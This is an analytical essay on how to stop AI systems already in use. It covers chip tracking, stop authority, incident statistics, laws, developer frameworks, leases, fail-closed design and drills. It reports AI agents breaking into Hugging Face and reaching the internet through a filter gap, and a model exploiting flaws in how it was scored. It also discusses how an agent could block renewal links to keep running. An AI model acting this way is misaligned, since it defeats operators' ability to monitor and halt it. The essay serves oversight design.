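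The time a chip takes to answer a message shows roughly where it is, because nothing travels faster than light. A server at a known location sends the message, and the chip returns a reply that proves its identity. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia but not in mainland China. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to detect smuggling to another continent, but not to identify the building a chip is in.

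The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's questions about it. The other evidence also suggests that tracking is feasible. Researchers have demonstrated location verification on H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Nvidia has since made its own version compulsory for some customers.

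Nvidia has also disputed the need for tracking. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying there was "no evidence" of chips being diverted. The Fund gives an estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled to China.

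Security is a more serious objection. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* warns that attackers could exploit any feature that makes a chip report its position. The Action Fund replies that location checks need no kill switches, backdoors or changes to hardware. This is a good defence of the bill, since someone who broke into a location system could learn or falsify where chips were but could not turn them off. The same defence would not work for an operating licence, which is meant to disable chips, because an attacker who controlled the system could disable thousands at once.

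Another objection is that a government mandate would make American technology look government-controlled and push foreign buyers towards alternatives, as the technology trade association ITI argues in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. Supporters respond that companies, not the government, would hold the location data, and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A foreign buyer might reasonably worry that a later Congress could change those terms.

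The bill is now likely to become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for it and two related bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The bills needed only his approval to join the package, according to Faisal, but Congress had not yet passed the package by 4 December. If it does, the Commerce Department would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. That could help officials find a chip, but they would still need someone at the data centre to switch it off.

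## Who can order a stop, and how often harmful AI has been stopped

A switch at the data centre is useful only if someone is entitled to order the stop and willing to do it. The Boston escalator had a working stop button, but nobody pressed it for more than twenty minutes. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff could have ended a suspicious test run but decided not to.

### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that stopping a machine is a legal and institutional practice as well as a technical one, and that anyone who sets up a stop has to answer four questions. These are easy to answer for an escalator, but in the dispute over Claude Fable 5, the government and Anthropic agreed only on the answer to the first question.

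| Question | Perez's term | Escalator | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can be stopped? | Technical affordances | The moving steps | The hosted model |
| Who may order it? | Interruption authority | Anyone nearby | Disputed: the company, the government or both |
| On what evidence? | Epistemic triggers | A trapped passenger | Disputed: whether one narrow bypass was enough |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Epistemic standing | Anyone who can see the accident | Disputed: Anthropic's tests or the officials' judgement |

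A company that is free to stop its own model may still prefer to wait. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that shutting a system down has competitive and operational costs, so the incentives are "just not aligned" with using a kill switch. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shutdown would cost a developer $10 million in lost business and a suspected fault, if real, would do $1 billion of damage to other people. Stopping is worthwhile for society once the chance that the fault is real exceeds 1% (10 million ÷ 1 billion). A developer that expects to pay only 5% of the damage in compensation has $50 million at stake, so on financial grounds alone it would wait until the chance reached 20% (10 million ÷ 50 million).

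### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful system. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez set aside 80 to develop the coding rules and gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Each model coded every incident from the database's summary and up to eight reports, without access to the other's answers. The coding covered whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and what could have stopped it. AI was only incidental in 187 incidents, which left 1,213.

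In 972 of these incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. An apology, a later patch or a lawsuit didn't count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from a bright sky, killing the driver. Investigators and courts examined the case afterwards, but nothing had interrupted the car. The other 241 incidents ended in one of five ways.

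| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 | 13% |

The last row is the closest to what people mean by a kill switch, and it is the smallest. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after it began posting racist messages. California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro in 2022. Each stop depended on an institution with the authority to act.

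Perez also asked what had been missing in the 972 incidents without a stop. None was coded as impossible to stop in principle. In 340, someone had a stop available and didn't use it. In the other 632, someone would first have had to supply missing legal authority (506 incidents) or missing technology (126). For instance, American courts used a scoring system called COMPAS in bail and sentencing decisions for years after critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. Switching it off required no new technology, but neither the courts that heard challenges nor anyone else halted it.

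The balance reverses when the harm is physical.

| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

The pattern also reverses for agentic systems, a category in which Perez includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. Among these, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in 5. This matters for retrofitting because a legislature can give someone authority over a scoring system that courts already use, but if a security robot can't detect a child in its path, engineers have to build the missing part, and the owner may have to replace the machine.

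These 30 cases provide little evidence about the kind of agent that broke into Hugging Face, because only six involved software agents. Fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots.

Agentic systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 23% for systems that assist a human decision and 18% for simpler tools. Perez can't tell whether people were warier of agentic systems or the systems were more dangerous. Another possible explanation is that many of the agentic systems were vehicles, which already have regulators who can suspend a permit.

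### How much the incident figures can support

The 80% figure is a fairly reliable description of the database. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and Perez settled the rest by personal judgement or by rules fixed before the final results. Where no other rule applied, Perez decided doubtful cases against the article's thesis. Deciding them the other way would raise the no-stop rate to about 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the rate was 82.6%. However, both models can make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and corrected five.

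It is also unclear what counts as a stop. After a security robot ran into a small child at a California shopping mall in 2016, the mall withdrew its robots within days. Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete, but does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

The split between law and technology is much less certain. The models agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop had been feasible. More importantly, one coding rule treats every harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as a deepfake, as a gap in the law. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 were counted as technical instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. Perez acknowledges that the finding depends heavily on this choice and reports a narrower test, covering 78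 cases, in which the share falls to 68%.

There is a good argument for the rule, since a platform can delete a fake video without new technology if the law requires it. But deleting the video doesn't stop the model that made it, which may be an open-weight model on someone's own computer. Many of the "legal" cases are therefore about removing what a system produced, and stopping the system itself might have been much harder.

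Reported incidents cannot show how often people succeed in stopping dangerous AI, because if an engineer halts a faulty model before it hurts anyone, the case will probably never enter the database. Nobody knows how many of these unreported stops there have been. If there had been 5,000 alongside the 1,213 incidents, people would have stopped 84% of harmful or potentially harmful systems, but the database would still show 20%.

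The record also includes few of the cases that worry AI safety researchers most. Perez found only two in which a system resisted being stopped. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The May 2026 version of the database was too early to include the Hugging Face break-in.

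### Laws that apply to systems already in use

Perez examined forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. This count slightly understates how common such requirements are in law, because thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots and several others are voluntary documents that could not have bound anyone. Only three of the seven, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, deal with a system in operation rather than a service, a licence or a flow of illegal content.

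**The EU AI Act** requires high-risk systems to have a stop button (Article 14), which the human overseer at the company using the system can press. The Act gives no public authority that right. If the company has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend its use and tell the supplier and the regulator. A national regulator can order a supplier to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, and can give it up to 15 working days to comply. The Act sets the order in which companies must notify one another, but does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

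As adopted in 2024, Article 111 of the Act exempted high-risk systems already on the market by 2 August 2026 unless their design later changed significantly, although those intended for public authorities had to comply by August 2030. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules, to December 2027 for most uses, which should also move the cut-off for the exemption. A private hospital could therefore keep using an older diagnostic system for years without the stop button that an identical new system would need. The supplier also has a reason to avoid significant design changes, since they would end the exemption.

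For general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power works better for hosted models than for downloaded ones.

**South Korea** has the most direct emergency power. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the same article only lets the science minister recommend that companies install a shutdown function, so an agency could demand that a company use one it was never required to build. A newer Korean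 law on AI, in force since January 2026, funds research into how such a shutdown might work.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, deals with older systems most clearly. It gives them 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the state authority can have a system suspended or shut down if it determines that the system risks causing serious harm.

The United States has no AI law that lets an official halt a running system. California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, but neither law lets the office that receives the reports intervene. Officials have to use powers meant for other purposes, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 it ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete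 any model built from face data collected without proper consent. A later order made the pharmacy chain Rite Aid delete its facial-recognition models and banned it from using the technology in its shops for five years. The companies confirmed the deletions in sworn statements, which are weak proof because outsiders can't easily check that no copy survives.

### Proposals in the United States and Britain

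California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to create a shutdown capability before they began training a model, but not to add one to existing models. The bill defined a "full shutdown" as halting a model's training, the model itself and every derivative the developer controlled. A developer that had published a model's weights could therefore have complied while thousands of copies outside its control kept running. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and to write down in advance when they would order one.

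The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026, would add a public authority. The homeland security secretary could order a company to slow or shut down a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the main terms:

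| Provision | Terms |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | Training cost over $100 million in computing, and the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year |
| Rules on keeping a shutdown capability | Due 90 days after the bill becomes law |
| Reporting an incident | Within 15 days |
| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |

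Companies would have to keep the capability for systems they already offer, so this is a retrofit requirement. However, the revenue test could exempt new models. If officials counted each model's revenue separately, Fable 5 would have been exempt three days after its release, since it had earned nothing the year before. A developer that gives its weights away might never reach the threshold.

The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced it. The bill covers systems offered to other people, and incidents outside structured testing, but the break-in began inside a test of a model OpenAI had not released. Fifteen days is also a long time to wait for a report, since an agent can do its damage in four days.

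In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended. The Senate had its own proposals. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would also override state AI laws. In September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Congress had no timetable for voting on any of its three AI bills.

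On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, reviving parts of the 2024 bill he had vetoed, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites "inaction by Congress" and AI agents that had worked to defeat their developers' security. Its aims include faster oversight, independent audits and progress on an emergency kill switch, according to Cirrone (2026) in *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order*. Five days later, the state announced experts to help carry out the order, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). It is too early to say whether any resulting switch will apply to models already in use.

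The British government rejected calls for a kill switch that same month. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes the objection that AI created in the United States would still overtake Britain. This is a serious argument against Britain pausing its own AI development, but a poor one against being able to stop an AI system in a British hospital or power station, because the switch would be useful there no matter where the developer built the model.

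### What developers have promised in writing

Without a law, the decision to stop rests mainly with developers. Perez found no provision for halting a running model in any of three published safety frameworks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025). All three cover decisions to develop or release a model. Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment "as needed" in two of the three competitive situations it describes. Google DeepMind would not release a model if the remaining risk was unacceptable. OpenAI would halt further development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards.

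Microsoft's older Responsible AI Standard, from 2022, is more practical. It instructs development teams to describe how they would roll a system back or turn off its features, and how long each change would take to reach every place the system runs. Few company documents address the time needed to stop a system so directly. But the standard is written as if the means of stopping already exist, and it doesn't require anyone to build them.

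Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks are unacceptable. Each company judges for itself whether a model's risks are unacceptable. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a severe alert is more specific, but it covers experiments inside the company, not models that customers are using.

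Companies also stop work that no published policy obliges them to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic rolled back part of a model's training after finding that the model had learned to exploit flaws in how it was scored, and in April it froze some training environments. It didn't disclose either step until August. That month OpenAI paused internal work on a model called Astra wherever security fell short of its strengthened controls, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. These decisions suggest that developers will accept some delay for safety. Stopping a product with paying customers costs more, and a written rule would make it easier for an employee to insist on a stop. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system".

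### Whether governments should have the power

Supporters of giving the government power to stop AI systems first cite the developers' conflict of interest. The company that profits from a model also designs most of the tests and interprets the results. Anthropic warns in its own policy that future AI systems may do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, and may be capable of obscuring evidence. Customers may notice harm first, but they can't inspect the model. An official who doesn't depend on the model's revenue could act sooner. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* quotes Lieu as wanting the government to have "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models.

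Opponents worry about abuse because an administration could use a general stop power to threaten a company that criticised it or to help a competitor. Recent events give them reason to worry. A California court found that the government that would hold this power had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government also published neither the June directive nor a specific security finding to justify it.

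Refusing to pass a law doesn't remove that danger, though, because the government stopped Fable 5 without one. Anthropic accepted at the time that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A good statute would limit officials as well as companies, and the House bill does so in part. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get a decision within five days, with review by a federal appeals court after that, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the system, so if officials did nothing, a model could stay switched off long after the danger had passed.

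Officials can also make honest mistakes. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley told Hall that people may have to decide without all the information, and few regulators can yet evaluate a frontier model themselves. A mistaken order would affect every business that depends on the model, a concern TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises about the House bill. Public fear could add to the pressure to act hastily. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. They argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

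Perez's proposals address many of these objections. Perez says an emergency order should name the activity to be stopped, limit the effects on other users, give reasons, and state what would allow the system to restart and who decides. It should expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. Because the developer may not control every part of the system, Perez would also let officials direct such orders at cloud hosts and the gateways that carry an agent's requests. To improve the evidence, Perez would have customers report serious incidents to the regulator and the supplier at the same time, whereas the EU Act has them tell the supplier first.

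A power with these limits seems better than improvising, as happens now, at least for imminent and serious harm, but it would work only if one agency was clearly in charge. Korea lets any central agency demand a shutdown, which could produce conflicting orders and gives impostors more officials to pose as. A single agency is easier to verify, but it is a single point of failure if it is slow, mistaken or under political pressure. Perez adds that the agency needs a plan for working without the systems it may order stopped. Otherwise officials could lose the tools they were using to manage the emergency.

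## Design choices that keep a later stop possible or rule it out

An agency with a clear legal power to stop AI systems may still have no practical way to stop one when it needs to. Whether it does depends on engineering decisions the developer and its customers made earlier, usually for reasons unrelated to stopping. For example, they may run a local copy because it answers faster, allow anonymous sign-up to attract more users, or use passwords that never expire to avoid having to update them.

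### Six choices compared

| Choice | What it permits later | Can someone add it after release? | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central running instead of local | Refusing every request | The developer can for future models, but not for copies it can't reach | Network delay and privacy; one outage affects everyone |
| Identified users instead of anonymous ones | Stopping one person or group | Yes, the company that runs the accounts can, over weeks or months | Privacy and slower sign-up |
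| Short-lived credentials instead of permanent ones | Access that ends unless someone renews it | Yes, the owner of the account or tool can, often quickly | Constant renewals, which can fail |
| Registered agents instead of untracked ones | Finding every agent and sub-agent | Yes, whoever runs the harness can, for agents started from then on | A record that needs upkeep and protection |
| Reversible actions instead of final ones | Cancelling or undoing an agent's work | Often, by the owner of the connected tool, but not for past actions | Delay |
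| A tested fallback instead of an untested one | Stopping without causing new harm | Yes, the customer can, while the AI still works | A second system and staff time |

Once a developer has handed over copies of a model that it can't reach, it can't undo the choice to let that model run locally, though it can choose differently for the next one. A single product can also combine local and hosted models. A factory could use a small local model to recognise parts on a conveyor belt and send unusual cases to a large hosted one. The developer could then stop the large model, probably the more dangerous of the two, without stopping the belt.

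A developer can stop a user by blocking their account number, without knowing their name, but only until the user opens another account. To keep someone out, the developer needs something harder to replace, such as a payment card or an identity document, each of which gives the user less privacy. A separate company could check the documents and tell the developer only whether a new applicant has been banned before, so that the developer holds no passports that could leak.

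Replacing permanent credentials is usually easier. A company can put a small service between the agent and its accounts to issue keys that expire after a few minutes. It also has to cancel the old permanent keys, because the agent may have copied them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, a commercial product that works through credentials. It lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account.

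A register of agents should record who owns each one, which agent started it, which credentials it holds and what it has scheduled. If registration is optional, the register will probably miss the agents that matter most. The harness operator can prevent this by refusing model access to unregistered agents.

The owner of a tool can keep more of an agent's work reversible by slowing down the actions that nobody can undo. Perez points out that a rule can't change the physics of how long a train takes to stop, but it can limit the train's speed. The same reasoning applies to agents. At the rate Hugging Face recorded in July, a group of agents takes about 160 actions an hour. If the group's tools allow a total of only six final actions an hour, such as sending a payment or permanently deleting a file, a stop that takes an hour leaves about six actions that nobody can undo. The agents can still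 read and draft at full speed.

A company can add most of these features late, but it may have to interrupt its work to do so. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and in mid-August a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure computers.

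In a smaller case, OpenAI paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after it misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control before it restored limited access. Both pauses affected only OpenAI's own work, and either would have been much harder if it had affected paying customers.

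### How a lease works

Most software runs until someone stops it. Software with a lease stops unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run.

Suppose each copy of a model holds a 60-minute lease and asks a server for a new one every 10 minutes. Each renewal restarts the 60 minutes. When the operator decides to stop renewing, every copy has between 50 and 60 minutes left, depending on when it last renewed, so the stop takes effect everywhere within 60 minutes. If the server breaks down instead, every copy again has at least 50 minutes left. A failure lasting up to 50 minutes therefore interrupts nobody, provided the copies ask again as soon as the server returns. In general:

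longest time to stop = lease length

longest harmless failure = lease length − time between renewals

| Lease | Renewed every | Stop takes effect within | Longest harmless failure | Renewals per copy per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 4 hours | 24 hours | 20 hours | 6 |
| 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 50 minutes | 144 |
| 15 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 15 minutes | 12.5 minutes | 576 |
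| 6 minutes | 1 minute | 6 minutes | 5 minutes | 1,440 |

With a shorter lease, the operator can stop the model sooner, but engineers have less time to repair a broken server. Under the six-minute lease, a half-hour failure at night would shut down every copy for about 24 minutes. More frequent renewals don't solve this, because a copy can't tell whether the operator has decided not to renew or the server has crashed. Even if copies renewed every second, a 60-minute lease could keep them running for only about 60 minutes after a server failure, and they could run just as long after the operator decided to stop them.

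The operator can avoid much of the trade-off by having the server answer renewal requests with a signed order to stop. A copy that is still in contact can obey as soon as it receives the order, so the longest wait falls to 10 minutes. Only copies that have lost contact or are avoiding it can keep running for the full 60 minutes. The operator can then choose a fairly long lease for reliability without slowing most stops.

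A lease, which lets a model run for a limited time unless it is renewed, works only if the user cannot remove the check that enforces it. Leases therefore don't work for open-weight models. A user who can turn the computer's clock back an hour every hour can also keep a lease from ever expiring. Operators can enforce leases on their own servers, and chips that need authorisation to run could enforce them too, if manufacturers made such chips.

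A third possibility is to put the check in an outside service that the agent needs. A bank can refuse any payment order that comes with an expired credential, whatever the agent's owner has changed on their own systems. The agent would keep running, but it couldn't move money.

### Whether to stop or continue when contact is lost

The designer of a lease also has to decide what a copy does when the lease runs out because of a fault. Engineers say a system *fails closed* if it stops in this situation and *fails open* if it carries on.

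Railways have long used automatic air brakes that fail closed. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so if a train breaks in two, the pressure drops and both halves stop. This default works for trains because a stationary train is usually safe. A drone that stopped its motors whenever it lost its radio link would fall, so many drones fly home instead.

OpenAI has chosen to fail closed for its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks jobs on the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the mechanism. Monitoring software sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. OpenAI is trying to eliminate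 the delay of up to 35 seconds, which occurs because the system stores permissions temporarily.

These stored permissions are in effect very short leases. If Control Room breaks down or someone disables or tampers with it, the models reject requests until it is working again. A failure of a few minutes would probably interrupt all of OpenAI's frontier research. The company can tolerate that, but such an interruption would be unacceptable in a hospital that used the same arrangement to monitor patients.

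Designers should also consider who would benefit from cutting the connection. If a system fails closed, an attacker can shut it down by blocking its link to the renewal server. If it fails open, a criminal user can block the link to keep it running, and so could a misbehaving agent that controls its own network settings. An agent with broad access should therefore normally fail closed. Where a stop could hurt someone, the system needs a reduced mode for when it loses contact. It might finish its current task and refuse new ones, or hand over to a fallback that doesn't need the connection.

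### Positive train control: a stop added to a working railway

American railways have carried out one of the largest retrofits of an automatic stop, called *positive train control*. The system tracks a train's position and speed, and equipment on board slows or stops the train if the driver passes a signal or goes too fast. Official records include the retrofit's dates and much of its cost.

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train hit a freight train head-on at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. Investigators believe the driver missed a red signal while texting. On 16 October President Bush signed a law ordering railroads to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic cargo. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* notes that officials had been studying automatic train control since 1906.

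Most of the railroads missed the deadline. *Positive Train Control*, a 2015 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 20 of 29 railroads expected to finish one to five years late. According to Metro Magazine, railroads warned that they would have to shut down major routes unless Congress gave them more time. About two months before the deadline, Congress moved it to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two further years for railroads that met certain conditions. GAO found that almost all the railroads received the two-year extension.

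Positive train control was running on 87% of the required route by June 2019, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Next Steps for Positive Train Control Implementation* (2019). On 29 December 2020, the agency announced that the system was running on all 57,536 required miles (Federal Railroad Administration, 2020). The retrofit took twelve years and two months and finished five years after the original deadline.

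Before the work was complete, the government estimated the total cost at about $14 billion, or roughly $243,000 a mile. Federal grants and loans provided about $3.4 billion. GAO's *Commuter Rail* (2024) found that the system took up a median of about 4% of operating costs at the 17 surveyed commuter railways that could give complete figures. Most of the 17 expected to pay more in later years.

A retrofit also leaves people unprotected until it is finished. In May 2015 a train took a curve in Philadelphia at 106 miles an hour, more than twice the limit, and eight passengers died. Accident investigators concluded that positive train control would have prevented the derailment. When a commuter train derailed in the Bronx in 2013, killing four people, the line already had an older kind of automatic stop. But the railway had designed it to prevent collisions, so it did not keep the train from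 entering a 30-mile-an-hour curve at 82.

AI companies can copy software to thousands of servers in hours, while railroads had to fit equipment to locomotives and along the track. But AI companies would face a similar coordination problem. Trains often run on another company's track, so nearly 100 railroads needed equipment that worked together. An insurer that wanted one stop order to reach its software company, a gateway and a cloud host would likewise need all three to agree on how to handle it. AI regulators could also face a threat like the railroads' threat to halt traffic, because a deadline is hard to enforce if the only penalty is to switch off something people can't do without.

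Twelve years would be far too long for a rule about a particular model, because developers retire most models within a few years. It makes more sense to require stops in the parts that last longer, such as accounts, gateways and the software that runs agents. Regulators also knew which 41 railroads had to comply, but there is no such list of owners for open-weight models, which people can copy at home. Some AI agents might also try to get around a stop, a problem that doesn't arise with train brakes.

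### When the stop itself is the danger

The main objection to remote stops is that an attacker or a careless engineer could also trigger any mechanism that can stop every copy of a system. Both problems have already occurred in industry.

In 2017 attackers broke into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached its safety controllers, a Schneider Electric product called Triconex. These controllers are separate from the computers that run the plant, and they shut it down safely if conditions become dangerous. The attackers installed malware, later named Triton, that could alter the controllers' programs. They were able to do this partly because someone had left a physical key on the controllers in the position that allows reprogramming. Each controller has three processors that compare their results. When the attackers' changes made those results differ, the controllers shut the plant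 down, and investigators then found the malware.

The attackers probably hadn't meant to cause that shutdown. With full control, they could have stopped the plant whenever they liked or kept it running during a gas leak. Someone who took over an AI developer's stop system could likewise trigger or disable it, so the developer has to protect it against both misuse and sabotage.

The other example was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million machines had crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. A mistaken stop order could spread in the same way. The incident also shows why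 a stopped machine needs a separate way to receive the order to restart.

The objection is stronger where no remote stop exists yet. The operator of a hosted model can already refuse requests, and so can anyone who breaks into its routing layer. Controlling access to that power and naming who is responsible for it should reduce the danger. For a model on a customer's isolated computers, a remote stop creates a new way in, and the customer may reasonably prefer a switch in its own building. The Pentagon took a similar view of Anthropic's influence over Claude.

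### Making a stop harder to misuse

A common safeguard is to have several stop switches instead of one, which can be combined in different ways. In this invented example, each switch has a 10% chance of failing when someone needs it and a 1% chance each year of stopping the system by mistake.

| Arrangement | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a mistaken stop each year |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 10% | 1% |
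| Three switches, any one can stop the system | 0.1% | About 3% |
| Three switches, two must agree | 2.8% | About 0.03% |

Letting any one switch stop the system suits a research laboratory, where a mistaken stop does little harm, while requiring two switches to agree suits a power station. The figures hold only if the switches fail independently, and the Triton attack shows how easily that assumption can be wrong. The plant's three processors protected it if one part failed, but an attacker could load the same program onto all three. A company that wants independent ways to stop an agent could give control of the model account, the bank credentials and the network connection to three different teams with separate logins.

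Requiring two people to approve a stop protects against one stolen password or one angry employee, but it can delay the stop. If each person on call has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes, and only two people are on call, the chance that both answer in that time is 64%. With five people on call, the chance that at least two answer is more than 99%. Approval also has to depend on something an agent can't create for itself. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts after the July incident, and a rule requiring any two administrators to agree would not have protected against whoever controlled those accounts.

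CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by sending its update to a few machines first. If 1% of the affected machines had received it before the rest, and someone had noticed the problem in time, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases for this kind of update.

Stopping a system in stages works less well, because the activity being stopped continues everywhere else while engineers watch the first group. An operator could reasonably stage the withdrawal of a model that gives poor medical advice, but not of one that is helping someone attack a hospital. Restarts are better suited to staging, since there is rarely a good reason to turn everything back on at once, and a staged restart lets the operator check whether the fault is still there.

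### Whether AI developers practise stopping

Regular drills would test all these arrangements and the people involved. An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows the kind of failure a drill might have found. An agent in training used a gap in its network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

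Detection and the page to staff both worked well. A rehearsal with a harmless agent might have shown that the automatic stop was broken. About seven weeks later, OpenAI announced Control Room, with its 35-second limit. If the system performs as described, it removes most of the delay seen in September, but OpenAI has published no record of testing it in a surprise drill.

Developers have published more about testing detection. In one Anthropic test of 40 simulated attacks over ten trials, the company's monitoring missed 20 attacks every time and caught only eight every time, according to Axios. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. These tests show whether anyone would know that a stop was necessary, but not how long stopping the system would take.

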